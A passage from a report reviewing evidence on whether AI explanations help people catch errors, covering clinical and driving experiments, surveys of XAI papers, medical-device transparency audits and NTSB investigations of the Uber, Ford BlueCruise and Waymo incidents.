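Each kind of explanation made people follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect, and they produced the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. On these figures, adding written reasons to a prediction alone raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer could therefore report a real improvement in accuracy for a display that makes users worse at catching the AI's errors.

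Citations are easier to check than an account of a model's reasoning, but they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 dermatology physicians an AI's answers with the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

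Physicians made most of the harmful changes when they thought that at least one citation supported the AI. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. Physicians were not randomly assigned to convincing or unconvincing citations, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. Every participant saw citations, so the study can't show how the physicians would have done with the answers alone.

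Physicians can also catch dangerous advice without using the explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen that recommended drug doses for sepsis. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to spot.

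The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the most important inputs and the most influential training examples. The 19 physicians with usable data from eye-tracking glasses looked at unsafe recommendations more often than at safe ones, but did not pay more attention to the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They apparently recognised the doses as unsafe from their own knowledge. Festor and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so they could not measure whether the explanations helped in some less visible way.

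Other trials with clinicians had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, but also lists it among the trials that found over-reliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which only less experienced clinicians clearly benefited from explanations. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that people with no training were the most easily misled. Junior doctors may benefit because they still have something to learn from an explanation that an expert wouldn't need, and they know enough to check it, which a layperson can't do.

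*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct from incorrect advice. The trials above fit that conclusion well.

### Drivers, vehicle supervisors and factory workers

Experiments outside medicine are often simulations, and many measure how people feel about a system or how well they perform with it. In a 2015 study, *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

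In one study, drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but reported more negative feelings, so the safest message was not the one drivers liked best. The messages resemble those the EU's Machinery Regulation requires from some robots. But the study measured how well people drove after a warning, not whether they could recognise that the car had braked for a shadow rather than a real obstacle. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" in that situation may be slower to accelerate away from the car behind.

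Research on passengers can be even less relevant to oversight. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that answering passengers' questions could help them trust an automated car. They asked a video language model causal and counterfactual questions about four recorded driving scenes, and it answered correctly for three. No passengers took part, so the test did not measure what people would understand or notice.

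A simulation with remotely controlled vehicles comes closer to measuring oversight. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues asked 30 participants to direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence. Participants saw the plan alone, with the agent's reasoning, or with both the reasoning and its uncertainty.

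Participants made better decisions as the agent disclosed more, without taking longer or having a greater workload. The task resembles EASA's example of one person supervising several drones. The agent's reasoning was probably useful because participants could compare it with information the agent had not considered. The agent's designers had also written the display for this task, so the result does not show that a post-hoc explanation of a neural network would work as well.

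The best evidence for heat maps comes from factory inspection. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had workers at an electronics factory make 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. Workers whose AI marked the suspicious area with a heat map performed 7.7 percentage points better than workers who saw only the AI's score. In a parallel experiment with 5,650 judgements, radiologists looking for lung lesions performed 4.7 points better with heat maps than with the score alone.

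These results are more compatible with those of Jabbour and colleagues than they seem. A heat map saves a factory worker from searching, and the worker can see at once whether the solder at the marked spot is cracked. Knowing where an opacity is helps a clinician much less in deciding whether it is pneumonia or heart failure. The 7.7-point gain also combines two effects, because workers can improve by accepting more correct predictions and by overruling more wrong ones. Neither experiment used a model that its developers had deliberately biased.

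Evidence about people who run industrial plants is thinner. Fung and colleagues' seven practitioners rated hypothetical lists and did not have to find a fault. The nuclear regulators predict that operators will either second-guess an opaque system or trust it completely. An experiment could test this by having control-room crews work for several weeks with a simulator in which the AI rarely fails. A trial with 20 cases in an afternoon can't show how people behave after months of correct advice.

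### The case for validated performance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), well before most of these trials, that current methods could not deliver what their supporters promised for decisions about individual patients. Doctors have to guess what a model detected in the area a heat map highlights, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation can also be wrong, and it comes with no error rate of its own.

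Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend rigorously validating the model, on the developer's data and at other hospitals, and oppose requiring explanations for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as paracetamol, without a full account of how they work, because there is good evidence of their effects. If an X-ray model misses pneumonia in older women, a doctor reading one heat map at a time probably will not notice, but a study with enough older women will reveal the problem.

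The strongest reply is that explanations help people find faults that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could pass every test at a hospital where priests visit the dying but fail at one with different customs. The COVID-19 networks that relied on lettering at the edge of the film are a similar case.

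The experiments with users did not test this reply, so they are not evidence against it. In both examples, researchers with time and technical skill examined how a model behaved in general. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations for individual patients, so the two positions are compatible. A regulator could expect developers to use XAI to look for faults before sale without requiring a heat map for every patient.

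Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control over AI. They are right that a validation study measures only past performance. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients, and the measured error rate will no longer hold. But when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians very clear signs that a model had gone wrong, the clinicians mostly did not act on them. Regular checks of the model's accuracy on recent patients seem more likely than explanations to reveal the change.

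Contestability, a patient's ability to challenge a decision, is a separate reason to want explanations, and an experiment on diagnostic accuracy can't refute it. Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current concepts of explainability do not accommodate patients' interests. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), they proposed that patients should be able to learn what data a system uses, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and health professionals. A hospital could supply most of this from documents and validation results. A patient who suspects that the software used a wrong blood pressure reading needs to know which data it received, and perhaps whether a correct reading would have changed the result. The hospital can check the latter by running the model again with the correct reading,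 without a heat map.

In the trade publication HealthExec, Pearson quotes an article in which Babic and colleagues call the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare "likely overstated". They nevertheless accept that procedural fairness may sometimes justify using an interpretable model that is less accurate. For example, if software ranks patients for a scarce organ, patients who don't receive one can reasonably demand to know the rule. A post-hoc explanation that might misstate the rule would not satisfy them.

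Doctors also have a professional duty to give reasons. A doctor who recommends surgery has to tell the patient why, and "the software gave a score of 0.80" explains little. Usually the doctor can point to findings they have checked, such as a fever and an opacity on the film, but they can't do this when the model detects something they can't see. They could then truthfully say how often such a score has proved correct in similar patients, which is also how doctors justify acting on many laboratory tests. Passing on the model's written reasons would sound more like a medical explanation, but the doctor could unknowingly give the patient a false account.

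The trials support Ghassemi and colleagues' position on oversight, since explanations of single cases have not reliably helped clinicians catch errors. They do not justify banning explanations, which sometimes improve accuracy and did no measurable harm in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The trials also show a gap in the case for validation, because a hospital cannot tell from a model's error rate what its doctors will do when the model is wrong. Validation therefore has to include the people who will use the model, with enough wrong outputs to measure how often they notice.

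Alternatives to explanation need such tests just as much. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. For another group, the software hid these predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", and accuracy fell between these two figures.

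The team had used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, information a real product would not have. Even with that advantage, clinicians who saw the message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, withholding a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

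## What published papers, product files and accident investigations show

Experiments with users are rare in XAI research. Reviews have found them in anywhere from under 1% to about 20% of papers, a range that reflects differences in which papers were reviewed and what counted as a test. Public files on medical devices contain little about explanations, and there are almost no comparable files for vehicles and machines. In two of the best-documented crashes, investigators used logs, design rules, simulations and tests, but no XAI method.

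### How often papers test their explanations

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". From 606 hits, they selected the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. About one in three of these offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heat maps that look reasonable, and about one in five tested the method with users.

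The papers that went beyond anecdotes did not necessarily test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sort evaluations by 12 properties, including correctness (their word for faithfulness) and compactness (the size of the explanation). A paper that only counted the rules in its explanations would therefore not be classed as anecdotal, even though it had not shown that any of the rules described the model accurately.

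*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure. With a librarian's help, the team searched the publication database Scopus and found 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also mentioned some form of testing with people. The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported an experiment with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

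That figure is correct only if none of the 18,001 papers the team did not read contains such an experiment, which is unlikely. The second search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list of words did not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", the usual name for this kind of experiment, or one that said "we asked 20 radiologists".

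The earlier review suggests that Suh and colleagues' search missed many papers with user tests. One-fifth of the review's 312 papers is about 60, from 12 conferences alone, while Suh and colleagues found only 128 in a set nearly 60 times as large. The larger set would also include papers that apply SHAP to a new dataset, whose authors have less reason to run a user test than the inventors of a method. Suh and colleagues' figure is best read as a lower bound, although they point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

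Their definition of validation, however, is generous and includes any experiment with people on the proposed method, whatever its quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants, and several used only two or three experts. In many, students judged explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some tests asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Experiments like these would not show that a user can spot a wrong output.

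In healthcare, the 82 user studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues were what remained of 13,860 search results. After removing duplicates and screening, the team had 274 healthcare papers, and then excluded 192 of them:

- 84 contained no user study;
- 39 did not evaluate the explanation;
- 19 used a simulated AI instead of a trained model;
- 18 tested people without relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging breast cancer predictions;
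- 32 had other faults, such as missing details or no AI component.

The 82 papers that passed are 30% of the 274, but this is not a validation rate for medical XAI, because the search already required terms about evaluation and users. The 84 papers without a user study are more revealing, because they had all passed a screening of titles and abstracts designed to find user studies. Requiring a real model also has a drawback, since it would exclude the mammogram experiment on automation bias, which used made-up suggestions.

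| Review | Papers counted | What counts as validation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new methods from 12 conferences | Evaluation with users | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms | Any experiment with people on the method | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of those papers that mention testing with people | Any experiment with people on the method | 54% |
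| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 274 healthcare papers screened for user studies | A real model, an evaluated explanation and suitable participants | 30% |

The first row is the best estimate for newly invented methods, though its data end in 2020. A company that takes a method from a recent paper should assume that nobody has tested it with the product's intended users. The shares don't measure faithfulness.

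### What device files disclose

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The list shows each device's decision date, submission number, name, company, review panel and product code, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. None of these fields shows whether the device explains its outputs.

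Researchers can use the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to count devices by specialty or manufacturer, as a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* did in July 2026. To count heat maps, they would have to read the public summaries one by one, and the count would still be incomplete. The FDA leaves most of what applicants submit out of these summaries, according to Carey in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. A manufacturer may have tested a heat map and reported the test in the confidential file even if the summary does not mention it.

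The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not settle which devices contain a language model. The FDA encourages manufacturers to include this information in their public summaries but does not require it. The Medical Futurist states that no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026. But according to Innolitics, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model.

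*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) checked the FDA summaries of 1,012 devices against 17 transparency items. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined 14 radiology products in the EU's class IIb, a fairly high risk class. They searched company websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about development, validation, ethics and limits on use. Each answer earned 1 point if it was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55.

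The scores cannot show whether Europe or the United States is more transparent, because the audits asked different questions and used different documents. They also measure what a company has published, not whether it is true. A manufacturer could gain points by describing its heat map in detail without having tested it. The low scores do show that a hospital comparing products often cannot find basic facts about data and performance, let alone evidence that an explanation is faithful.

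EU device law will not close this gap soon. It requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest risk class. Most diagnostic software is in a lower class, so its maker can show the clinical evidence to the notified body without publishing it.

### Public files on vehicles and industrial systems

In the United States, automated vehicles have no public product file like the FDA's summaries. Some companies publish voluntary safety reports. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, suggests 12 topics for them but gives no method for judging the contents. NHTSA also publishes short files on suspected defects. One of these, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), names the driving system, estimates that 2,000 vehicles use it, and describes the suspected traffic violations, but does not give enough information to identify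 their cause.

NHTSA also publishes the crash reports that it requires from manufacturers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, doubts that these reports are complete. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Tesla filed 2,439 reports on driver-assistance systems between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Nine other manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars report most crashes to the company automatically, but Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum almost two weeks after it happened. A manufacturer may therefore have a low count only because it does not hear about its crashes.

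Industrial systems are even harder for outsiders to study. The source code and safety records covered by the Machinery Regulation go only to national authorities. The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but operators of critical infrastructure, such as power-grid controllers, register nationally instead.

Without such files, outsiders cannot find out how many driving systems or plant monitors offer explanations, which methods they use or whether anyone tested them. They also cannot tell whether commercial products do better or worse than the research models in published experiments. A supplier's competitors and customers would have the same public evidence whether its fault-locating tool was excellent or always identified the wrong sensor.

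### How investigators explained the Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Investigations as detailed as the one that followed are hard to find for medical devices or industrial control.

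The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) relies mainly on data the car had stored. Uber gave investigators the records of the whole trip and, at their request, played back the sensor data from before the crash. The investigators then built a timeline of the system's detections, its classifications of the object, and its predictions of the object's path. The first detection came from radar and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

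| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
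| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had reported no faults, and the system had detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). To learn why the system did not react, investigators compared the timeline with Uber's design. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without a record of the woman's movement, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also had no rule for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

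In the last second before the collision, another design rule held back braking so that the system could check the hazard or the employee could take over. Uber had added this one-second delay to the system's emergency response because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the system was programmed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In this case it could not, so the system planned to slow down gradually.

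Engineers had written these rules, so investigators could read them and find that the system discarded its tracking history, without using a heat map or SHAP chart to interpret a neural network. They could reconstruct the timeline because Uber's system, unlike an end-to-end driving model, passed named objects and predicted paths from one stage to the next.

The investigators checked Uber's data on the vehicle's speed and other motion against records from Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. They also visited the site at night and found that visibility was much better than it appeared in the dashboard video.

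Uber and Volvo each simulated the crash under different conditions. Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough, because Uber had changed several things at once. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her walking speed and direction, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

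Video from inside the car showed that the employee had looked down towards the place where she kept her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one, a decision that an explanation of the model could not have revealed.

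It remains partly unclear why the system misclassified the woman. NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, but it also describes how the system could predict the path of someone it had recognised as a pedestrian elsewhere on the road. Her distance from a crosswalk therefore explains the wrong path prediction better than the wrong classification. Feature attribution on the stored lidar data might have shown why the system classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. That would have helped Uber's engineers improve the classifier, although the investigators could explain the crash without it.

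### Two Ford crashes and a Waymo car

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. Three people died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. This time the investigators had much less information.

In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what BlueCruise detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. The investigators never found out why the recording failed, and they could not establish whether the sensors had detected the stationary car.

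In Philadelphia, the module saved two seconds of data. It recorded no vehicle ahead for most of that time, then a stationary one 15 metres away, 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence score of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The log therefore shows why the car did not brake, but not why the score was so low. The module also saved one camera image per second, each only 120 by 160 pixels. Engineers could hardly have rerun the detection software on such images, so even a faithful explanation method would have been of little use.

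NTSB used published crash-prevention tests to judge whether the system should have reacted. The highest speeds in those tests were well below those of the two Fords. Ford also said it did not expect current sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond the system's capabilities. Drivers can use this finding to decide when not to rely on the system, which may be more useful to them than an explanation of how it reaches its decisions.

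The investigators could explain the driver-monitoring system much better. In San Antonio, it rated the driver as attentive, although he had looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, because a simple rule reset the distraction timer after even a brief glance ahead. In Philadelphia, it gave a high-confidence rating of attentive to a driver who appeared to be holding a phone. In a test that required no access to the model, the investigators had another person hold a phone upright in a similar car and found that the system did not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.

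Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data, partly with a special tool from a supplier. Without the company's help, NTSB and the police could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. According to KTVZ, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which is about how Ford designed the system and what it chose to record.

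In the most recent case, on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

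The question identified exactly what the software was uncertain about, which a heat map would not have done, but the assistant still answered incorrectly. The recorded exchange shows investigators the step at which the decision went wrong, but not why the software was uncertain about a bus with flashing red lights or what the assistant could see.

Similar behaviour may also have had different causes. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the company said that a software issue had contributed to earlier cases in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. In January, a person answered the car after it stopped and before it decided to proceed. An engineer who knew only that the car had stopped and then passed the bus might have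 looked for the same software fault. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the preliminary report in March 2026.
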